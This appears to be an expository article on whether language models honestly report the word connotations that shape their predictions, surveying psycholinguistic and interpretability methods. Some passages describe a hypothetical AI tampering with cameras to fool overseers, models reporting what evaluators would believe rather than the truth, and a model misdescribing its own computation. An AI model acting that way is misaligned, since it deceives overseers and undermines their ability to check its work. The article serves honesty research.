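# Do language models report the connotations they use to predict words?

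## What it means to use a connotation and to report it

"Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe a person who spends little money. They share this literal meaning, or denotation, but differ in connotation, which is what a word suggests beyond its literal meaning. A writer who picks "thrifty" usually approves of the habit, while one who picks "stingy" disapproves. Such choices matter in politics. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) takes its title from two phrases that refer to the same people but differ sharply in connotation.

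Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and connotations help them do this. After the words "Everyone admires how", "thrifty" is a better guess than "stingy", so a model that predicts well has to register the difference somehow. But it may not describe that difference correctly when someone asks. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed studying whether models report connotations correctly, as a small, checkable case of the much larger problem of whether an AI system will report the information it has when people can't check its answers.

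### Predicting a word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens yields the probability of a whole string. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. For a string x of T tokens that follows a context c, the log probability is

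log P(x | c) = log P(x₁ | c) + log P(x₂ | c, x₁) + … + log P(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

The log probability of a string is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the string. Suppose that after "Everyone admires how" a model gives "thrifty" a probability of 0.002 and "stingy" a probability of 0.0001. Their natural logarithms are about −6.2 and −9.2, and the difference of 3.0 means that "thrifty" is twenty times as probable. This kind of difference is a prediction score. It measures how strongly the next-word probabilities favour one option over another, and it doesn't require asking the model a question. An answer score measures the same kind of preference in the model's reply to a direct question, for example by comparing the probabilities of "approval" and "disapproval" after the model is asked what "stingy" expresses.

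Developers first train a base model only to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a chat model. Both kinds assign probabilities to text, so both have prediction scores. Answer scores are less well defined for a base model, because it may not answer the question. Given a question about "stingy", it may well continue with more questions, because the text looks like a vocabulary quiz.

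### Christiano's question

Christiano's proposal, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, starts with a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. Its trainers want to ask it questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about literal meaning against a dictionary, but they have no independent way to tell whether the speaker of a French sentence seems angry or sad. So they train the model to answer well on grammar and definitions, and then wonder whether it will also answer well about tone.

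| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected the model for using that kind of knowledge in that way. Every box in the upper row has a tick because all three kinds of knowledge help to predict French text. The question mark means that we can't tell from the other five boxes whether the model will also report connotations without being selected for it. Christiano wrote that the model uses connotations to predict words, then asked, "But will it tell us what it knows?"

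Tone in this grid is a property of a whole sentence, while a connotation is a property of a word or phrase. Christiano switches between the two. Testing single words is narrower and easier to score, because an experimenter can swap "thrifty" for "stingy" without changing the rest of the sentence.

### Why the two can come apart

The training objective doesn't directly reward agreement between the connotations a model uses and those it reports. When a base model is trained on a question about the word "stingy", it is rewarded for predicting whatever followed the question in the document. That was a correct answer if the document was a textbook, but it may have been a joke or a confident mistake if it was a forum. Training never rewards the model for basing its answer on its own probability of "stingy" after "Everyone admires how".

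Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrated the difference with a grammatical example. One measurement compares the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The other compares the same two probabilities after a question that contains the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that did the second task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. In the six models they tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, the two measurements agreed less as the task and the wording moved away from plain next-word prediction.

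Chat training narrows the gap in some places and may widen it in others. People write or rate the answers, so the training favours true answers where those people can tell right from wrong, and answers that look right to them where they can't. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, another 2021 piece, Christiano described two policies that such training might produce. The model could answer honestly to the best of its ability, or it could predict how a human would answer. Both policies do well on every question that people can answer reliably, so the training data does not favour either one.

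A model may also give a wrong answer, with no strategy involved, because it never learned to put this kind of information into words. Christiano told a reader in the discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* that he did not think a model necessarily knows how to talk about tone, or how to translate its internal beliefs about tone into a description.

In one well-documented case, a model did arithmetic one way and described another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the internal computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations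 that people wrote, but had to learn to do the sums by itself. Similarly, a model could learn the connotation of "stingy" from thousands of sentences that use the word, and learn what to say about the word from the much smaller number that discuss it.

Still, a gap between the connotations a model uses and those it reports is not inevitable. Dictionaries and style guides describe many connotations, so a model has good text to imitate when it answers questions about a familiar word. The easiest way to answer many different questions about words could also be to reuse what the model has already learned for prediction. Christiano attributes roughly this hope to optimists, who think honest reporting is a natural thing for a model to learn.

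### Implicit and explicit knowledge

In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) called the two sides of the gap explicit and implicit knowledge. A model's explicit knowledge is the set of questions it answers correctly, with reasonably high probability, when someone samples a reply. For example, most replies to the question of how many legs an ant has will involve the number 6, so that fact is explicit. A model's implicit knowledge is the set of answers that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text. In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tightened both definitions by adding a fixed limit on computation.

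They argue that the explicit is a subset of the implicit. Sampling a reply is itself a randomized algorithm that uses only the model's probabilities, so an algorithm with access to those probabilities can extract anything that sampling can. The reverse does not hold, because anyone with access to the probabilities can compute the log probability of a given sentence, but the model generally cannot report it when asked. Estimating it from sampled replies also takes many samples if the sentence is unlikely, because a continuation of probability p appears about once in 1/p samples. Seeing "stingy" even once in the example above would take around ten thousand samples, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the string.

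Implicit knowledge in the 2025 sense is so broad that Hongler and Emil include perfect chess play in it for any model that can recognise a legal move, since an algorithm could in principle search the whole tree of moves. Showing that a connotation is implicit knowledge therefore tells us rather little. The more useful notion is latent knowledge, which is information that already affects a model's predictions, or that researchers can find in its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), whether or not the model reports it in its answers.

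The subset relation also doesn't guarantee that answers and predictions agree. A model's probability for the reply "disapproval" after a question and its probability for "stingy" in an ordinary sentence belong to the same overall distribution, but they can conflict. The relation also holds only within a single model. An experimenter who takes predictions from a base model and answers from the chat model built on it is comparing two different sets of probabilities. Hongler and colleagues note that later training can make a model refuse questions that its base version could have answered, and that explicit knowledge is ill-defined for base models. A mismatch between the two models may therefore mean that training changed the model's associations, rather than that the chat model has them but doesn't report them.

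### True, matching, and from the same source

Suppose a model replies that "stingy" expresses disapproval. Three separate questions arise about that reply:

- Is it true of the language?
- Does it match the model's own predictions?
- Did the same knowledge produce both the reply and the predictions?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a distinction close to the one between truth and matching. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the answerer's own model of the world. For example, if a language model's training text used "thrifty" mainly as a sneer, calling the word an insult would be honest but false. Calling it a compliment would be true of English in general but inconsistent with the model's predictions.

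Treating a model's next-word predictions as its beliefs is a further step, and a doubtful one for many subjects, since a model can predict that people will write something false. The step is easier to defend for connotations, because a connotation is largely a fact about how people use a word, and training on text captures that use. Still, a word's true connotation is not always clear. In semantic prosody, a word takes on a positive or negative colouring from the words it usually appears with, and people may rate such a word as neutral even though they use it mostly in positive or negative contexts.

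Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The models did well both when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave the two sentences and when the researchers asked them which was better. Yet the two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models are well behind today's, and the study tested grammar, but it shows that a model's accuracy is weak evidence that its answers follow its predictions.

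A match between a model's report and its predictions does not show that both come from the same source. A reply about "stingy" might repeat a dictionary note that the model has memorised, while its predictions draw on associations learned from ordinary sentences. The two would agree because the dictionary is right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this kind of doubt about an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences and then asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights behind the choices at .54 and .50. The models could not have inferred the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. But training might have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case the models retrieved that description without drawing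 on the process that made the choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) addressed that remaining uncertainty in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They use "faithfulness" to mean that a report matches behaviour, and "grounding" to mean that it arises from the process it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with those implied by its choices at only about 0.25. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. So the model initially used the information well but described it badly, and further training in using the information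 also improved its descriptions.

They then estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting in 32 matched pairs of models. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the models that reported faithfully and 0.08 in those that didn't. This is evidence that choosing and reporting share a source, but the setting was narrow, since the experimenters had installed the preferences themselves. It is weaker evidence about connotations, because a model absorbs those from text that both uses the words and talks about them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access, meaning they can report on themselves better than an equally informed outsider could.

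### What the case stands for

Christiano's main interest is in systems that, by making predictions, build up knowledge that no person has. One of his examples is an AI that buys a stock because it has inferred that a merger is coming. He wants the system's answers to draw on any knowledge it uses to trade well, so that its owner can learn about the merger. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more dangerous case, in which a system predicts what cameras will show and picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The system's predictions depend on the tampering, but the people watching see only scenes where all seems well.

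In that situation, nobody can mark the answers that matter most. Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator gives perfect feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it, any training method that does not favor some equally capable systems over others may produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. Such methods therefore cannot guarantee honesty, but how often they fail is a question for experiments.

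Connotations make such experiments possible because researchers only pretend not to know the answers. Bilingual speakers can judge tone, so researchers can withhold those judgements during training and use them afterwards to grade the model's answers. This pretence makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. Christiano's own main worry about the analogy was that honest answers about French sentences resemble text the model has already seen, which helps it give them, and that this help will disappear once the questions concern things no human has known.

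## Choosing test words and measuring their effect on prediction

Before asking a model about a connotation, an experimenter has to show that the connotation affects the model's predictions. Otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the model never learned it. A model can describe an obvious connotation, such as that of "stingy", by repeating a dictionary definition. Less obvious connotations make a harder test, but people disagree more about the right answer.

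### Openly loaded words

Pairs like "thrifty" and "stingy", or "estate tax" and "death tax", are the simplest test words. Researchers can find more in connotation lexicons, which are lists of words labeled with their connotations. In *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, Allaway and McKeown (2020) built one that labels 7,578 English nouns and adjectives on six aspects: whether society values the thing, whether the word is polite, whether the thing does good or harm, whether it is tangible, whether the word is positive or negative overall, and which emotions it evokes. Of 2,216 pairs of synonyms in the lexicon, 74.3% differ on at least one aspect. For example, "relentless" and "persistent" have opposite labels for social value, and the lexicon links "weariness" but not "fatigue" to sadness.

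That percentage probably overstates how many pairs would suit a test. Tangibility is closer to literal meaning than to connotation, and some of the pairs are hardly synonyms, such as "supporting" and "suffering". The labels are also rough, because Allaway and McKeown derived them by rule from older word lists. When nine researchers labelled 350 of the words by hand on four of the aspects, the lexicon matched their majority label 64.2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about whether a word was neutral, and only about one label in ten was the opposite of the human one. The lexicon is therefore a good source of candidate pairs, but people should check them before use.

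Openly loaded words have another drawback, which the psychologists Hauser and Schwarz (2023) illustrate with "kill". The word is negative in itself, and it also usually appears near negative words, because people mostly speak of killing pests and enemies. If a model predicts something unpleasant after "kill", the experimenter can't tell whether the word's own meaning or the words that usually surround it led to the prediction. Loaded words are still useful for checking the method, since a measurement that shows no difference between "thrifty" and "stingy" is unlikely to show a subtler one.

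### Words that people rate as neutral

The standard example of semantic prosody is "cause". When people rated words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), "cause" scored 5.13, almost exactly the midpoint. Yet in a large collection of web English, the words that most often appear among the four words after it include "problems", "death", "damage", "harm", "pain" and "cancer".

In one of Hauser and Schwarz's experiments, 405 people read a sentence about a substance that either "causes" or "produces" endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue. Endocrination doesn't exist, so nobody could know whether it was good or bad, but 72.9% of those who read "causes" judged it bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces".

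In another experiment, 601 people read that a politician's legislation had either "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. They rated how those families would feel about it on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like), and the average ratings were 3.0 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced". Part of this larger effect may come from a change in the sentence's literal meaning rather than its tone, because "additional work" can mean a burden or new jobs, and the verb helps readers decide which.

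In the human study closest to next-word prediction, people who completed the sentence "The new supervisor caused …" used more negative words than people who completed "The new supervisor produced …".

Readers might be reasoning about the writer's intentions, for example that nobody would choose "caused" for good news. To test for a more automatic association, Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, flashed a verb on a screen for 200 milliseconds and timed how quickly students classified a second item as positive or negative. Four of the verbs usually appear with positive words ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide") and four with negative words ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle"). In a test with pictures as the second item, 89 students took 582 milliseconds to classify negative pictures after a verb from the negative group and 628 after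 one from the positive group. Positive pictures took 613 milliseconds after a verb from the negative group and 576 after one from the positive group. Control verbs that had the same pleasantness ratings but don't usually appear with either kind of word did not produce this pattern.

The controls matter because the eight verbs were not perfectly neutral. "Restore" had a rating of 5.9, and the test that found no significant difference between the two groups had only four words in each. Its reported F value of 3.50 corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be large in a bigger sample. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the same eight words to four chat models and again found no significant difference in the models' ratings. With so few words, a gap smaller than about 1.7 standard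 deviations could not have reached significance in an ordinary t-test. A new experiment would need many more words to show that a model rates the two groups alike.

Hauser and Schwarz estimated how many such words there might be. They combined two public data sets to get, for 13,772 words, both the rating of the word itself and the average rating of its usual neighbours. They then flagged words that met two conditions:

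- The neighbours' average was at least 10% of the scale above or below the neutral midpoint.
- The neighbours' average differed from the word's own rating by at least 10% of the scale.

This left 307 words, or about 2.2%. These are only candidates, since a strongly unpleasant word with mildly unpleasant neighbours would also pass. An experimenter who wants neutral words like "cause" has to add a third condition, that the word's own rating is close to 5.

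Another check is whether a word's literal meaning already explains which words appear with it. To ease something is to make it less severe, so whatever a person eases is normally bad. A model that predicts "pain" after "ease" may be using only the definition, and easing pain is a good thing. "Lack" is the reverse case. Hauser and Schwarz give it positive prosody because people usually lack good things, such as skills or power, but "he lacks skill" is a criticism. "Cause" is a better test word than either, because nothing in its definition implies that the result is bad. The definition of "utterly" doesn't imply anything bad either, but the word has negative prosody compared with its synonym "totally". In another experiment by Hauser and Schwarz, people formed a worse impression of a man who came back "an utterly changed man" than of one who came back "a totally changed man".

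Linguists disagree about whether semantic prosody is a kind of connotation. Ma, Pastells and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* that Sardinha and Stubbs seem to use the two terms as synonyms, while Louw separates them. For Louw, the connotations of "urchin" come from knowledge about urchins, such as where they live and how they behave, whereas a word's prosody comes from the words around it and takes a large collection of text to establish. Stewart adds that prosody is typically hidden from speakers, who notice connotations much more easily.

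The disagreement affects how to score a model's answer. In the broad sense used so far, "cause" has a negative connotation because it changes what people infer about endocrination, so the answer "neutral" is incomplete. If a connotation has to be something that speakers recognise, "neutral" is correct, and most people would give the same answer. It is safest to ask a narrower question with a less disputed answer, such as whether the words that usually follow "cause" are mostly good or bad.

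### Verbs that take sides and passages with a tone

A single positive or negative label is too simple for many verbs. In *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) use the example "x violated y". A writer who chooses this verb presents x as the wrongdoer and y as the victim, and implies that y had some value and is unhappy about what happened. A connotation frame records such implications in nine labels, each positive, negative or neutral. Three labels give the writer's attitude towards the subject, the writer's attitude towards the object, and the subject's attitude towards the object. The other six give the effect on the subject and on the object, and the value and state of mind of each.

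Frames are useful for testing whether a model tracks the target of an attitude. The frame for "suffer", for example, has the writer sympathising with the person who suffers and disliking the thing suffered, whereas an overall score would combine the two attitudes. An experimenter could measure such an effect on prediction by giving the model an invented context such as "The minister lectured the judge. Most people sided with the" and comparing the probabilities of "judge" and "minister" as the next word. Repeating the measurement with "advised" in place of "lectured" would show how much the verb contributes.

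However, people find these judgements difficult. In a pilot study, Rashkin and colleagues found that annotators struggled with verbs shown without context. They therefore put each of 1,000 common verbs into five short generic sentences and collected three judgements on each sentence. Agreement was still low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (read like Cohen's kappa). But on the aspects where annotators could choose positive, neutral or negative, fewer than one comparison in ten paired a positive label with a negative one. Verbs on which annotators mostly agree are therefore usable, but the frames of the others are weak evidence of what a model ought to answer.

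The tone of a whole passage is closest to Christiano's original example of angry or sad French sentences. It is also the hardest to control, because two passages with different tones usually differ in many words, some of which may state the feeling outright. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) offers one solution, a fixed template. A short film review contains either two positive words ("incredible" and "enjoyed") or two negative ones ("horrible" and "hated"), then ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the researchers check which adjective the model expects next. This makes the effect easy to measure, but it brings back the openly loaded words.

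Speech allows a cleaner comparison, because a person can say the same sentence happily or sadly. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) used such recordings to test models that take audio as input. In that paper, "prosody" has its older meaning of pitch, timing and loudness. For written text, the nearest equivalent is to change only one word in a longer passage.

### Turning probabilities into a score

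A connotation that affects people doesn't necessarily affect a model. In Chinese, the standard passive marker, *bei*, usually introduces something unwelcome, so it suits "beaten" better than "praised". Ma and colleagues report that Google Translate and ChatGPT 4 both used it to translate "I was praised by my teacher". The translations are grammatical but wrongly suggest that the praise was unwelcome. An experimenter therefore has to measure each connotation's effect on the model being tested.

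For a word like "caused", the measurement could go as follows:

1. Choose a synonym that people don't associate with good or bad things to the same extent, here "produced".
2. Write contexts in which both words fit, such as "The new supervisor caused" and "The new supervisor produced".
3. List some negative continuations ("damage", "trouble", "pain") and some positive ones ("confidence", "joy", "relief") before looking at any results.
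4. Give the model each context and add up the probabilities of the continuations in each list. If a continuation takes several tokens, multiply the probabilities of its tokens first.
5. Divide the negative total by the positive total and take the logarithm.
6. Subtract the synonym's result from the test word's result.
7. Repeat this for many contexts and average the differences.

In symbols, the log ratio for a word w in a context c is

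L(w, c) = ln [ P(negative | c, w) / P(positive | c, w) ],

and the prediction score for "caused" in that context is

D = L(caused, c) − L(produced, c).

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Context ends in | Negative | Positive | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caused | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 |
| produced | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The score is 1.79 − (−0.69) = 2.48. A score of zero would mean that the two verbs have the same effect. Replacing "produced" with "caused" makes the ratio of negative to positive continuations twelve times as large.

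The subtraction in step 6 is needed to remove the effect of the context's own associations. Suppose the probabilities after "produced" had been 0.24 and 0.04. Their ratio is also 6, so the score would be zero, even though "caused" still leads mostly to bad things. The model would predict bad news about new supervisors whichever verb the sentence used.

It also helps to check how much of the probability the lists cover. In this example, the listed words have a combined probability of 0.35 after "caused". If they had only a thousandth of the probability, the ratio could still be large, but it would be weak evidence about the model's typical predictions. The probabilities should also come from the same model that will later answer the questions.

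### What else can change the score

Word frequency is the easiest confound to handle. "Damage" is more common than "joy", which would raise the negative total after almost any verb. If frequency raises both verbs' ratios by the same factor, subtracting cancels it.

Word frequency is still a problem when the loaded word is the one the model predicts. In the earlier example, some of the model's preference for "thrifty" over "stingy" after "Everyone admires how" could be due to one word being more common than the other. Researchers can correct for this by also measuring the difference in log probability after "Everyone complains about how" and subtracting it from the original difference. The result is the effect of changing praise to complaint.

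Topic is a bigger problem, because "caused" may raise the probability of "cancer" simply by being common in writing about illness. In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) tested eight models on the materials of three psychology experiments. The models almost always gave even a highly anomalous word a higher probability if it was related to the preceding text or to the most likely continuation. To reduce this problem, the context can establish the topic before the test word appears, and the lists can use positive and negative words from the same topic, such as "relief" and "pain".

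A model's knowledge of the world also affects the score. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compares plausible sentences, such as one about an actor winning an award, with less plausible ones, such as one about an actor winning a battle, and finds that a model's log probabilities reflect the difference well. A context about a factory fire would therefore make "damage" more likely regardless of the connotations of "cause". Experiments with people avoid this problem by using invented outcomes such as endocrination, and experiments with models can reduce it by using contexts in which good and bad results are about equally likely.

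Synonyms also differ in grammar. "The new supervisor caused" can continue with "him to resign", but "The new supervisor produced" can't. A verb with more possible constructions has less probability left for the nouns in the lists. The ratio between the two lists' totals stays the same if both shrink equally, but they may not if the lists differ in form. "Damage" can follow the verb directly, whereas "promotion" needs an article, so comparing uncountable negative nouns with countable positive ones would create a false difference. Both lists should contain nouns of the same grammatical type.

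The choice of continuations determines what the score means. "Cause damage" is close to a set phrase, and a model might have learned it as a unit without any general link between "cause" and bad things. In the noun version of their 2022 experiments, Hauser and Schwarz guarded against this by using twelve nouns that were not among the words that most often follow any of the verbs. An experimenter can also test for it with two pairs of lists, one made up of words that often follow the verb and the other of words that rarely do. A high score on both pairs is better evidence of a general association than a high score on the common words alone, which suggests memorised phrases.

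Prosody also varies between genres. Ma and colleagues cite figures showing that 66% of *bei* passives in Chinese literary texts occur near negative words, compared with 51.5% in news. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that scientists may often use "cause" in contexts unlike those of everyday English. Averaging across genres could hide an effect that is strong in one of them, so the contexts should be scored separately by genre as well as all together.

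Even with these precautions, two synonyms will rarely have exactly the same effect, so the experimenter should run the whole procedure on pairs that people consider equally neutral, such as "begin" and "start". A score of 2.48 for "caused" is unremarkable if such pairs often score as high as 2 or as low as −2, but striking if nearly all of them score between −0.3 and 0.3.

### Connotations in a model's activations

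A high prediction score shows that the word changes the model's predictions, but not how. The model might represent "caused" as generally negative, or it might have learned many separate links to words such as "damage" and "harm". Some researchers try to answer such questions by looking at the model's activations. The activations at one point in a text work like the coordinates of a point in space. Researchers look for a direction in that space along which positive and negative texts differ. They can then measure how positive or negative a new text is by how far it lies along that direction.

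Finding such a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. Activations can contain information that later stages of the model don't use, and removing that information would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

Information about emotion is also easy to find in much simpler systems. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested older word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words around it in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story, ignoring their order, was enough to distinguish stories about twelve emotions, although the stories never named the emotion. The area under the curve, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 to 0.88. Hauser and Schwarz had also found that such vectors place "cause" much closer to words like "filth" and "death" than to words like "freedom" and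 "love". A language model that starts from similar vectors will probably contain the same information, whether or not it uses it.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, then h − (h·v)v is h with that direction removed. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to h, which they call steering, to push the model towards one end of that direction.

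In an early demonstration, Radford and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of product reviews and found a single number inside it that tracked whether a review was favourable (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). When they held this number at 1, the model wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, it wrote complaints about wasted time and money. The number therefore affected the words the model produced, but every text was a review, and reviews are mostly praise and complaint.

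In 2023, Tigges and colleagues extended the idea to GPT-2 and Pythia, general language models that are small by today's standards. They compared five ways of finding a sentiment direction from their film-review templates and got similar directions from all of them. One that they derived from a few dozen English adjectives also gave plausible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. They then swapped only the component of the model's activations along the direction between real film reviews with opposite sentiments. Using the best direction, this reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

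However, they had trained that best direction specifically to change the output. The four directions they found from activations alone reversed only 12% to 17% of the verdicts. In another test, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. Removing it only at the commas eliminated 36%, which suggests that the model stores a running summary of the tone at punctuation marks. Both results on real reviews come from prompts that ask for the review's sentiment, so they are closer to answer scores than to prediction scores. The templates test prediction more directly, and swapping the best direction on them reversed every prediction.

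More recent work studies many emotions instead of a single positive-to-negative direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, and showed that these directions influence behaviour such as sycophancy. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes emotion directions that are consistent across datasets and languages. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the expected effect in all nine models tested, both base and chat. At similar steering strengths, the measured changes ranged from +17 to +7,591 across models. This was mostly because the models' activations are arranged differently, so the raw size of a steering effect doesn't show which model relies more on an emotion.

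Sofroniew and colleagues derived each emotion direction in Claude from stories in which a character feels that emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the possibility that such directions track the situation in the story rather than the emotion. Fear usually comes with danger, for instance, so a direction derived from stories about fear may represent danger. Pairs of synonyms could help to separate connotation from situation, because "thrifty" and "stingy" can describe exactly the same situation. If a direction responds differently to them in that case, the difference comes from the choice of word.

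Steering also has a general limitation. A model may respond when researchers push its activations in a direction that it doesn't normally rely on. Removing the direction is a better test of reliance, provided that researchers compare it with removing something else of the same size. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 chat models. Probes, which are small classifiers, trained on these directions alone told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. When the researchers removed the directions completely, the models' own accuracy at labelling tweets fell by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point.

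But the first removal also altered about 6 times as much of the activations as the random removal in the smaller model, and about 23 times as much in the larger one. So Khan and colleagues scaled it down to match. The scaled-down removal lowered performance on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random removal did. On film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

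These small figures show that most of the original nine-point drop can't count as evidence for emotion in particular. The emotion directions may still be important, since matching the sizes meant removing only a small part of them. They also overlap heavily with ordinary positive and negative sentiment, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the models were using.

None of these experiments used words like "cause", but the same method would apply. A researcher could find a positive-to-negative direction using only openly loaded words, remove it while the model reads "The new supervisor caused", and calculate the prediction score again. Suppose the score drops from 2.48 to near zero, while removing a random component of the same size leaves it at 2.4, and the model's grammar is unaffected. That would be good evidence that the model treats "caused" as negative in the same way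 as it treats "horrible". If the score stayed high, the model might have separate links between "caused" and particular words, or a second copy of the same information elsewhere in its activations. Comparing the lists of common and rare continuations would help distinguish these explanations, since separate links should mostly affect the common ones.

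## Asking about connotations and scoring the answers

The score for a model's answers depends much more on the experimenter's choices than a prediction score does. A model that has learned what usually follows "cause" may still answer badly because it misreads a rating scale or tends to pick the first option. Whether its answer counts as correct may also depend on the scoring standard.

### Four ways to ask about one word

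The table shows four questions about "cause" and a way to score the replies to each. A higher score always means a more negative report.

| Format | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | How good or bad are the results that people usually describe with the verb "cause", from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good)? | How far the rating falls below 5 |
| Forced choice | Are the results that people usually describe with "cause" good or bad? | ln P("bad") − ln P("good") |
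| Yes or no | Are the results that people usually describe with "cause" bad? | ln P("yes") − ln P("no") |
| Free explanation | What does the verb "cause" suggest about a result, beyond its literal meaning? | Share of replies that mention bad results |

To give a rating, a model has to turn an association into a number. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for psychologists who want word ratings from models. It warns that a model may use too narrow a range of ratings if the question gives no examples of extreme words. It also reports that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, tended to give whole numbers even when the instructions allowed decimals.

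If the experimenter can see the model's probabilities, a weighted average recovers some of the lost detail. Each possible rating r counts in proportion to its probability:

E = Σ r · P(r).

In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (Martínez, Molero and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rated the concreteness of expressions such as "shoot a film" from 1 to 5. For that expression, the most probable rating was 4, with a probability of 0.646, but 3 had a probability of 0.346, so the average weighted by probability was 3.66. Across 62,889 expressions, these averages agreed slightly better with human ratings than the most probable ratings did.

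A forced choice requires less precision, but models can favour an option because of its position. Hu and Levy therefore asked each of their comparison questions twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results. A model with a slight negative association may also choose "neutral" if it is an option, which hides the association. Comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" can still reveal it if their combined probability is high enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

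A yes-or-no question suggests an answer, so a model that tends to agree with suggestions will seem to report the connotation. Asking the same question about "produce" and subtracting that score removes the effect of this tendency, just as subtracting the synonym's result did for prediction scores.

In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open chat models, which rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales. They treated each rating as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the word shared by all models, the model's general bias, the model's own deviation on that word, and noise. Subtracting a synonym's rating cancels the general bias but not the deviation on the particular word. Those deviations made up 34.0% of the variation in ratings of how masculine or feminine a word is, but only 4.8% of the variation in ratings of how positive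 or negative it is. So the models largely agreed on which words are positive, though this doesn't show that they were right.

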